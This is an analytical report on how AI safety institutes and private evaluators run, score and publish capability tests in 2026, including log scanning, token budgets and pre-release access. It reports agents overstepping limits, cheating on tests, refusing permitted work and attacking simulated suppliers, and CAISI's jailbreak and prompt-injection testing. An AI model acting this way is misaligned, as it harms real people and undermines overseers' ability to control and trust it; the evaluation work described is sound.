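In April 2026, researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and four other organisations published a common method for analysing logs in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). The paper illustrates the method with a hacking test on which a model had done unexpectedly badly. The model had made ten attempts at each of 40 Cybench tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

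1. Define the purpose. The researchers wanted to know whether anything had made the results inaccurate.
2. Prepare a database. They gathered logs from several models, removed empty and incomplete runs, and put the rest in a common format.
3. Explore the logs. They read some low-scoring runs and found agents declining steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" found a few more cases but missed refusals in other wording.
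4. Refine the question. They narrowed it to whether refusals were causing failures, and listed signs to look for, including an agent wandering off the subject.
5. Develop a scanner, a program or AI model that looks for those signs. Theirs was an AI model that sorted whole transcripts into four groups, from no refusal to persistent refusal.
6. Validate the scanner. They compared its labels with a researcher's on a sample of transcripts.
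7. Use the results. An evaluator might rerun the tasks that a model refused, or test whether some tasks provoke more refusals than others.

The second step needs care when an evaluator suspects a faulty set-up. A crash may leave a run incomplete, so removing incomplete runs could remove evidence of the fault. Dubois and colleagues let the evaluator decide, based on the purpose of the analysis.

In validation on 400 samples, the scanner chose the correct label out of four 99% of the time. For detecting any kind of refusal, its F1 score was 0.998 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanning model but credits the score to Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model achieved it. After looking at the validation results, the researchers widened their definition of an indirect refusal and compared the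 scanner with the same validation set again. Like tuning a prompt on the final test questions, this can make the score higher than it would be on new samples.

An accurate scanner can still be wrong about most of what it flags if the behaviour is rare. Suppose models cheat in 0.3% of 10,000 runs, and a scanner finds all 30 cases but also flags 1% of honest runs. It will produce about 100 false alarms, so roughly three-quarters of its flags will be wrong. People therefore still need to check the flagged runs, as they did at CAISI. They also need to check some unflagged runs to estimate how much the scanner misses.

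The paper is good evidence that evaluators are converging on how to find problems. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI confirms that it contributed lessons from its cheating study. It also advised on the design of Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI built with the company Meridian Labs. The paper uses Inspect Scout for its examples. Dubois and colleagues include METR's spurious failures among the things to look for. But 12 of the 20 authors work at AISI, with one each from CAISI and METR and none from Apollo or Irregular, so the paper may reflect AISI's practice more than anyone else's.

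The agreement also does not cover scoring. Dubois and colleagues suggest rerunning refused tasks and closing loopholes, but they set no rule for how a cheating run or a spurious failure should affect the score. Two evaluators could follow all seven steps on Sol's transcripts and flag the same runs, yet one could report a horizon of 11.3 hours and the other more than 270 hours.

### What published reports disclose

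Outsiders usually can't repeat a test that uses private tasks or an unreleased model, so they depend on what the evaluator publishes. UK AISI recommends that every report include the results of checks for refusals, bugs and similar problems. CAISI recommends sharing transcripts or, if that isn't possible, the configuration and the method used to review the transcripts.

CAISI has seen how useful published transcripts and logs can be. The maintainers of SWE-bench publish the logs behind its leaderboard, so when users discovered that agents could find future versions of the code in a project's history, other people could check how much this had affected the rankings. CAISI also learned from published transcripts that other evaluators ran the benchmark offline, while CAISI was allowing internet access.

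The table below compares AISI's and CAISI's cheating studies, METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Apollo's results for the same model, which OpenAI published in its system card. These accounts had different purposes, so an empty cell is not evidence that an organisation refuses to share the item.

| Item | AISI, July 2026 | METR, 2026 | CAISI, late 2025 | Apollo, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes: five named models | Yes: final version and one without safeguards | Yes: named models | Partly: comparison with older models and pre-release versions |
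| Scaffold | | Partly: named but not described | Partly: some of the tools | |
| Budget | | | | |
| Attempts | Yes: 475 runs per model | | Partly: one per task on SWE-bench Verified, varying numbers elsewhere | |
| Settings tried and dropped | Partly: several revisions of the monitor | Partly: results under three scoring rules | Partly: old and new wording of some task rules | |
| Uncertainty | Partly: rates described as lower bounds | Yes: intervals for two of three estimates | Partly: rates described as lower bounds | |
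| Logs | Partly: short quotations | Partly: descriptions of cheating | Partly: excerpts | |

The budget row is empty, although AISI and Irregular had asked evaluators in March 2026 to publish their limits. Without the budgets, both cheating and success are harder to interpret. An agent that is about to run out of tokens may be more likely to look for a shortcut, so two evaluators with different budgets could find different cheating rates for the same model.

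AISI has published much fuller details elsewhere. Its study of 6,390 transcripts describes the scaffold, the five tools, the limit of 2.5 million tokens and the number of attempts, but does not name the models. Readers can judge the quality of the experiment, but they cannot tell which company's model refused a third of the work. The 2026 cheating study names the models but gives less detail about the set-up.

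The US institute has also documented its testing better than its column suggests. The US AISI (2024) report on OpenAI's o1, which the institute tested jointly with its British counterpart, has separate sections on agent design, the number and cost of attempts, uncertainty, sampling settings and transcript review. An institute can therefore document a pre-release test in some detail.

How much METR discloses depends on the kind of test. For public models, the November update by Kinniment and colleagues has separate parts on methods, robustness checks and how they estimated task difficulty. In a summary that Anthropic could edit, METR calls Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based mainly on one AI research task and on information from Anthropic. The judgement may well be sound, but readers can't work out its margin of error.

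METR's published intervals leave out some of the uncertainty because its analysis treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in those times and found that the intervals widened by 14%. The effect could be much larger if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts. An error as big as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so Sol's 11.3 hours could be anything from about 5 to 26 hours. METR's estimate of how fast horizons are doubling is more robust, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

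Time horizons are also an uneven unit. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons so that readers can see where the scale is reliable.

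Publishing complete logs would answer many of these questions, but it would also reveal private tasks and their solutions, which developers could then train on. CAISI suggests releasing logs for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private. The evaluator would probably have to replace the published tasks, and good tasks are already scarce. For hacking tests, it would also have to remove any working attack that a reader could copy.

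## Where government testers accept weaker elicitation

It makes sense to call elicitation weaker only when the evaluator, or a comparable organisation, has said that a different set-up would reveal more of what the model can do. A low score or a small budget isn't enough to show that an evaluator did too little. On HealthBench, for instance, every model stopped improving long before it ran out of tokens.

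Why an evaluator accepted weaker elicitation also matters. If it would make the same choice with unlimited money and no risk of harm, the reason is the purpose of the test. If it would elicit capabilities more thoroughly when the agents couldn't hurt anyone, the reason is safety, and if it would do so with more staff, time or computing power, the reason is resources. In practice these reasons overlap, and evaluators don't always say which one was decisive.

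### AISI's fixed cap

By this definition, AISI uses weaker elicitation for its hacking trend line, because it accepts that its 2.5-million-token limit and simple scaffold understate what frontier models can do.

AISI gives two reasons for the cap. A fixed limit lets readers compare Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, with earlier and later models. And without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them.

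AISI fixed the cap to make results comparable, but a common limit of 50 million tokens, which it used in its mid-2026 study, would be just as fair. It set the cap so low because it is short of hard tasks, and a low cap makes old tasks difficult enough to distinguish between new models. AISI therefore accepts weaker elicitation partly to compare models and partly because writing and timing harder tasks would take a lot of expert labour.

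The token cap changes what the test measures. A model that needs 2 million tokens for a task passes, and one that needs 3 million fails, although the extra million would cost an attacker about 85 cents at the prices AISI paid for its long runs with Claude Opus. The cap is also becoming less of a handicap, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeed almost every time on the longest tasks even with it.

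AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months in February, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out any one model. This suggests that the trend under the cap doesn't depend on a single model. But a government preparing for attacks also needs to know how capable the models are today. AISI's cyber ranges, where agents get up to 100 million tokens, are a better guide to that.

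### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's published evaluations mostly cover Chinese models with public weights, and their purpose is to rank those models against American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 40% of the Cybench hacking challenges, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

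CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the benchmarks before it saw the results. It ran the model on its own cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that its copy worked properly. For agent tests, it ran every model in the same simple scaffold, the ReAct agent that comes with Inspect.

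CAISI then combined the scores with a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5 and eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months.

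CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget. That makes its elicitation weaker on at least this benchmark. CAISI's stated reason is that it held budgets and scaffolds constant so that it could compare models.

Weaker elicitation distorts the ranking if it hurts some models more than others. If a tight budget halved every model's odds of success on every task, the formula would rate the tasks as harder and the distances between models would stay the same. But AISI and Irregular found that newer models gain more from large budgets, so a tight budget could make the American lead look smaller than it is. A generic scaffold could have the opposite effect if DeepSeek's model depends more on a tailored one. To find out, CAISI would have to run each model in the best set-up it could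 find and see whether the eight-month lead changed.

### The same models in different hands

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers DeepSeek V4 Pro too, along with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI and Irregular also tested GLM-5.2, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), so two government testers can be compared with a private one on the same model. The table covers only hacking.

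| | AISI | CAISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 70 short tasks; simulated networks | 285 capture-the-flag challenges; ExploitBench, on turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks | Short tasks; multi-stage attacks; open-ended research on real software |
| Limit per attempt | 2.5 million tokens on short tasks, 100 million on networks | 1 million "weighted" tokens on challenges, 300 messages on ExploitBench | Not stated |
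| Tailoring to the model | None, apart from repeating refused tasks | Developer's recommended settings | Not stated |
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Opus 4.5 on networks | Similar to Opus 4.6 | In a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less reliable |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Opus 4.5 on short tasks, below Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones | 32% of the challenges, the same as GPT-5.4 mini | Not tested |

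All three put GLM-5.2 near Opus 4.6, although their tasks and limits differed. AISI and Irregular also both found that GLM-5.2 struggled with later stages. On AISI's The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It often got through the early stages of Irregular's multi-stage attacks but solved none of them.

The institutes' figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro are closer than they look. AISI puts the model about five months behind on short hacking tasks, while CAISI puts it eight months behind across all five fields. CAISI also used its statistical model to estimate the 32% from a subset of runs, so that figure is weaker evidence than the other models' scores.

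AISI repeated the short-task comparison with 50 million tokens and a larger set of 96 tasks to check whether its token cap had affected the results. Each Chinese model still matched the same closed models, so the weaker set-up did not visibly affect how these models ranked.

CAISI's token budget is probably larger than AISI's cap, though it looks smaller because the two institutes seem to count tokens differently. CAISI counts each token the model writes in full and each new token it reads as 23% of a token. It then adds 2% of all the tokens the model reads, including the history it rereads at every turn. AISI seems to count rereading in full. It estimates that a 100-million-token run with DeepSeek V4 Pro costs $1.19, or about a cent per million tokens. CAISI lists DeepSeek's price per million tokens as $1.74 for new text and about 1.5 cents for text the servers have already processed, so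 nearly all of AISI's 100 million tokens must have been rereading.

CAISI's limit of 1 million weighted tokens can allow a longer run than AISI's cap of 2.5 million. If an agent's history grows by 2,000 tokens a turn, half of them written by the model, CAISI's limit would last about 190 turns, in which the model would process some 36 million tokens altogether. AISI's cap would last about 50 turns.

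Giving every model the same number of tokens is also only one way to compare them fairly, because the same number of tokens costs more with some models than with others. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model. If each run had an independent 2% chance of success, the attacker would have about a three in four chance of at least one success, while an evaluator making ten attempts would most likely see none succeed.

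### Public weights without fine-tuning

Anyone can download the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so neither institute needed a company's permission to fine-tune the models or remove their refusals, but both institutes still did less than an attacker could.

CAISI did make one adjustment that mattered, which was to run the mathematics tests with a three-line formatting prompt from Z.ai. The prompt only asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence, but CAISI found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on the three sets of problems, level with the best American models, but would have appeared clearly behind them without the prompt.

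But CAISI didn't test any version of the models whose trained refusals of harmful requests had been removed, whether by fine-tuning or by "abliteration", which edits the weights directly. CAISI accepts that its tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards therefore give only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Refusals probably made little difference to the hacking scores, because GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI checked for them. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and AISI got round this by asking again.

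AISI says it pursued no specific elicitation for the Chinese models and probably underestimated them slightly as a result, but it doesn't say how it arrived at "slightly". Treating models equally is reasonable for judging which company trained the better one. But AISI presents the lag of four to seven months as time for defenders to prepare before current frontier abilities become available without safeguards. For that purpose, the relevant model is the best one an attacker could make from the public weights, including by fine-tuning it to hack better. If such training were worth two months of progress, defenders would have two to five months instead.

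Limited staff and time are the most likely reasons for this choice, though the two institutes don't say so. Neither comparability nor access fully explains it. Fine-tuning as thorough as OpenAI's work on gpt-oss needs specialists and a large computing budget. AISI does use fine-tuning when the question calls for it. In October 2026, it reported that fine-tuning might undo one safeguard for public protein models, filtering their training data.

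Time and access limited the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes published it a week after Moonshot released the model and before the weights were public. They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability is based on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, and has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

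They didn't shorten the runs, however. Kimi K3 got ten attempts at The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens each. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack once. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, but it shows that the model can complete the attack. A cap of 10 million tokens would almost certainly have hidden this, since AISI has not seen a model finish the range on fewer than 30 million.

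### Internet access after the July incident

AISI used to give agents in its hacking tests open internet access and switch off the developers' cyber classifiers. It did this because capable human attackers have the internet and it wanted to measure the most the models could do. In late July 2026, during a comparison of two cyber ranges, agents in 10 of 122 runs took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It stopped all related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models.

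AISI now requires teams to justify internet access in hacking tests. It is building controls for these tests that let an agent reach some parts of the network but not others, which it already used in its other evaluations. It is also adding monitors that can block an action during a run. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the changes it had made and the work that remained. It had resumed demanding hacking tests by 10 November, when it began its four days of testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

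By AISI's own earlier reasoning, restricted access is weaker elicitation. An attacker who comes across an unfamiliar server can read its documentation, download an existing program to attack it, rent a computer to receive stolen data, and trick an employee into helping. An agent on a restricted network may have to write its own attack program, and may use up a fixed token budget before it finishes. Its score would then be lower even though its skill hadn't changed.

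Other precautions could also weaken elicitation. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the open internet, because it wasn't clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told. Adding an explicit ban to the prompt makes sense, but a criminal wouldn't include one. If a monitor stops a run, the evaluator also has to decide whether to exclude the run or count it as a failure, as it does when an agent cheats.

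AISI responds that detailed controls can "preserve the realism these evaluations need" while limiting what agents can do. That is plausible for tools and documentation, which an evaluator can put on an approved list or copy onto the test network. Realism is harder to preserve for attacks that depend on deceiving people, because the evaluator would have to simulate the victims. AISI has started to use simulations for related questions. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

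AISI hasn't published a measurement of how much the new limits lower scores. It could estimate this roughly from old transcripts by listing the outside sites that agents used legitimately in successful runs and checking how many the new controls would allow. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy shows that whatever limits applied in November didn't prevent success there. But internet limits would matter least on a range like this one, which contains everything needed for the attack.

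One of the repairs should improve elicitation. In some of the July runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI is adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. This will remove a cause of undeserved failures and a reason for agents to look for forbidden solutions.

Safety is clearly the reason for the new limits, and it applies outside government too. CAISI already restricted internet access in its tests, but to prevent cheating. NIST (through CAISI, under its new name), the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its voluntary guidance advises anyone training or evaluating highly capable agents to strengthen containment before restarting them after an incident. A private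 evaluator who followed it would give up some of the same realism as AISI.

### Cheaper tests

The official guidance that comes closest to accepting weaker elicitation is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which leaves open whether lower-compute versions of a test count as good practice. The network wrote this with third-party evaluators in mind, because they will often be short of money. It did not say that governments may economise on their own tests of dangerous abilities.

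Computing costs don't seem to explain CAISI's token budgets either, at least for small models. CAISI weights tokens roughly by the prices companies charge, so a million weighted tokens cost about as much as a million output tokens, which is at most $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI could run all 285 of its hacking challenges once, at the full limit, for less than $1,300, or with ten times the token budget for about $13,000. The largest models cost several times more, and CAISI has fitted its ability scores to 35 models, so testing them all would cost much more. Even so, an institute with up to $10 million a year could afford a few long runs on the hardest tasks, though staff to read the transcripts would be harder to find.

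AISI has tried to save compute without weakening the test. According to AISI, its open-source tool optstop keeps running a task while the result is uncertain and stops when the estimate is precise or stable enough. This is efficient for estimating a success rate, but it needs care when the evaluator wants to know whether a model can do a task at all. Ten straight failures look stable, yet a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would produce them about 60% of the time. An evaluator looking for the upper limit should use the compute saved on easy tasks for longer runs on tasks that no model has solved.

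### Where government testers push harder

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 contains some of the most thorough elicitation that any of these organisations has published, but this is in the chapters on security. To find out whether an outsider could hijack an agent through a malicious email, calendar entry or document, CAISI tried 31 public attacks on each model. It used a development set to pick the best attack for each combination of model, task and route, then measured that attack's success on a separate test set. It also ran five automated searches for new attacks tailored to each model. To test the models' safeguards against hacking requests, it chose the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model.

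In a single report, CAISI gave every model the same simple scaffold when it measured ability, but tailored its attacks to each model when it measured security, because an average attack is a poor measure of how secure a system is. The staff and the institute's finances were the same in both cases. This is the best evidence that CAISI chose common settings to suit its purpose, not because it lacked skill or money.

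Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so an evaluator who counted only how often the model complied could have mistaken a vague answer for a successful attack. CAISI therefore also measured how detailed the answers were.

Governments also get versions of models that the public can't use. CAISI tested the abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards disabled, and AISI says developers let it switch off classifiers because it is a trusted partner. Some testers outside government get similar access. METR and SecureBio, for example, received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards.

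AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information in their tests. This claim is hard to check because the information that would prove it is secret. AISI's specialist-built cyber ranges are better public evidence of strong elicitation. None of the private organisations has published hacking tests in which agents work for as long as they do on AISI's Zero Energy range.

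Independent testers have also accepted weaker elicitation, for similar reasons. In its forecasting study, Apollo compared models in a simple scaffold with a token limit close to AISI's cap. Apollo's "modest" effort on GPT-4o is harder to justify, because Apollo used the result to judge what the model could not do. METR ran only five tasks in its ten days with Opus 5.5 because its time and staff were limited.

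Irregular does not report a token budget or scaffold for its tests of GLM-5.2. The model's failure to solve any multi-stage attack could therefore mean that it could not sustain a long attack or that its runs were cut off early. AISI's runs make the first explanation more likely, because GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones even with a budget of 100 million tokens, but readers need AISI's test to interpret Irregular's result.

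## Mandates, contracts and the right to publish

No British or American law gives AISI, CAISI, METR or Apollo a right to see an unreleased model. An outside evaluator needs the developer's agreement to test a closed model before its release, and in September 2026 AISI found that it could also need the US government's agreement. By contrast, anyone can run GLM-5.2 for as long as they like, because Z.ai published its weights.

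### AISI's voluntary agreements

AISI depends on companies' permission to test unreleased models. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, AISI has no regulatory power, and companies don't tell its researchers how they train their leading models. If a company supplies only a version that refuses dangerous requests, or allows only four days for testing, AISI can ask for more access or time but can't require it. The company can also ignore the results. Transformer made this complaint about GPT-5.5, and argued that frontier developers shouldn't be the ones to decide whether their own models are safe to release.

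MPs raised this problem repeatedly in 2026. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons in May that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. More thorough elicitation would not have helped, because AISI could not have stopped the release whatever it found.

In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of both Houses, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It wanted an oversight body "with teeth" that would regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). In October, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with AISI (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).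 Its report of 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in Britain's protections. The second is the lack of statutory powers for model access, and another is the lack of a power to stop.

The government has not promised to fill these gaps soon. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. AISI's access therefore remained voluntary in early December.

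A legal right of access would improve elicitation only if Parliament specified in the law the kinds of access that Charnock and colleagues list. A company required only to hand over "the model" could supply the public version for three days, with its refusals intact and its reasoning hidden.

Giving AISI legal power over companies could also make them less willing to share information with it. OpenAI has shown AISI how its classifiers label each attack in real time, which a company might hesitate to show a body that could fine it. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. A separate regulator could hold the legal power and step in when a company refuses to cooperate, while AISI continues to work with companies informally.

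### CAISI's agreements and the American framework

CAISI also began with voluntary arrangements. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving AI security and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). By October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were both working voluntarily with CAISI and AISI on safeguards, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. Google, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to pre-release reviews in the United States.

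According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, an executive order of June 2026 provides for the US government to have a voluntary preview of "covered models" before any other trusted partner sees them. A classified threshold determines which models are covered. The preview can last up to 30 days, or about 21 working days. If CAISI had a model for the whole period, it would have about twice as long as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5.

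Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) recounts that on 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

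Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by July the administration was also choosing which companies could use new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, carried by ChinaTechNews). A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. That may be legally accurate, but a company that has just had two models taken off the market has good reason to treat government requests as mandatory.

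In one respect the American system gives companies less than licensing would, since an applicant for an ordinary licence knows what standard to meet and can usually appeal against a refusal. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised its testing framework in August but did not release it. Outsiders therefore don't know whether companies must supply versions without safeguards, what token budgets the government's testers use, or whether a model could pass because the testers elicited too little of its capability.

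### The models withheld from AISI

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI beforehand. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. In its announcement, Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that some people in Britain feared that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models.

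The British government did not criticise Anthropic in public. A Cabinet Office statement said that AISI continued "to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" (Jones, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026). Other developers were still cooperating. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers off before the model's public release that same week (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

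Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and also gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model.

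Mythos 5.1 is the only model that Anthropic clearly withheld. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI would also miss Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September, but neither company had confirmed this. The reports establish that the White House made a request to OpenAI, but not that OpenAI withheld a particular model.

The dispute lasted less than three weeks after it became public. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its request. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI would keep its pre-release access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change. He was "very confident"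 that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before its release, with the cyber safeguards off. OpenAI was therefore still giving AISI the kind of access that strong elicitation needs, but this doesn't show what Anthropic has done since October.

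AISI can lose most of its testing time even if the US government only asks to test first. If a company shared a model 30 days before release and the US review took three weeks, AISI would have nine days left, or about six working days. AISI estimated in 2024 that a test with manual elicitation takes one to two weeks, so it might have to skip adapting prompts and scaffolds to the model. It could finish after the release, but the company would already have made its release decision.

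A British law would not have fully solved the September problem. Parliament could make access for AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain, which might work for a general release such as Opus 5.5. But Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers, so it would have lost no British sales by refusing access. And if American export controls forbade what British law required, an American company would probably obey the American government, which could shut it down.

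### Who can hold back a result

METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check the post for confidential information and intellectual property, but would not approve METR's conclusions about safety or risk. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. It can freely publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information that is now public.

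The contract gave OpenAI more power than that understanding suggests. METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight" or as accountability the public can rely on METR to provide. It still considers the work an excellent step forward, because companies and evaluators can try out methods without the extra friction of a formal oversight relationship.

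A right to block publication can distort the public record even if companies seldom use it. Suppose evaluators complete 20 tests under such contracts and reach worrying conclusions in four. If companies block two of those four and none of the others, the public sees 18 reports, of which two are worrying. That is 11%, compared with a true share of 20%. Readers could allow for the difference if they knew that two reports were missing.

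For this reason, permission to disclose a redaction is valuable. METR had it during its longer assessment of Anthropic, but mentions no similar permission in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The informal understanding offers some protection, since a company that broke it would lose METR's trust, but METR might not be free to say why.

AISI answers to ministers, who disclose little about its access to models. In January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on such matters because of commercial and security sensitivities, but that AISI aims to publish results where it can (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). So when AISI publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it had no access,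 found nothing of interest or kept its findings private.

The Star reports that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy makes for stronger tests, because AISI can elicit a dangerous result, such as a working attack, and show it to officials even if it could never publish it. AISI can also choose to publish quickly, as it did with its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, which came out six days after Anthropic announced the model.

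CAISI's most detailed recent reports cover Chinese models with public weights, for which it needed no developer's permission. METR also produced its three reports on Chinese models independently of the companies. The public knows much less about CAISI's work on unreleased American models, and the Associated Press has reported that CAISI stopped publishing its research. Evaluators are therefore freer to publish about models that anyone can test than about those where hardly anyone else can check the results.

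Apollo's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol appeared in OpenAI's system card, so OpenAI chose how to present them. Apollo published its own summary of its GPT-5 tests, so readers can compare it with OpenAI's account. Without a separate summary, readers have to trust that the developer reported the unfavourable results as fully as the favourable ones.

### Who pays for the tests

AISI receives £66 million a year from British taxpayers and has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. It could use these facilities to fine-tune a Chinese model with public weights, but it can't run a closed model on them unless the developer provides the weights.

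AISI doesn't depend on developers for income, but it has reasons to stay on good terms with them. It wants access to their next models, and many of its staff came from AI companies. Ian Hogarth, its chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Recent events are mildly reassuring about AISI's independence. On 28 September it published its unflattering findings about GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, and six weeks later OpenAI still let it test GPT-6.2 Astra.

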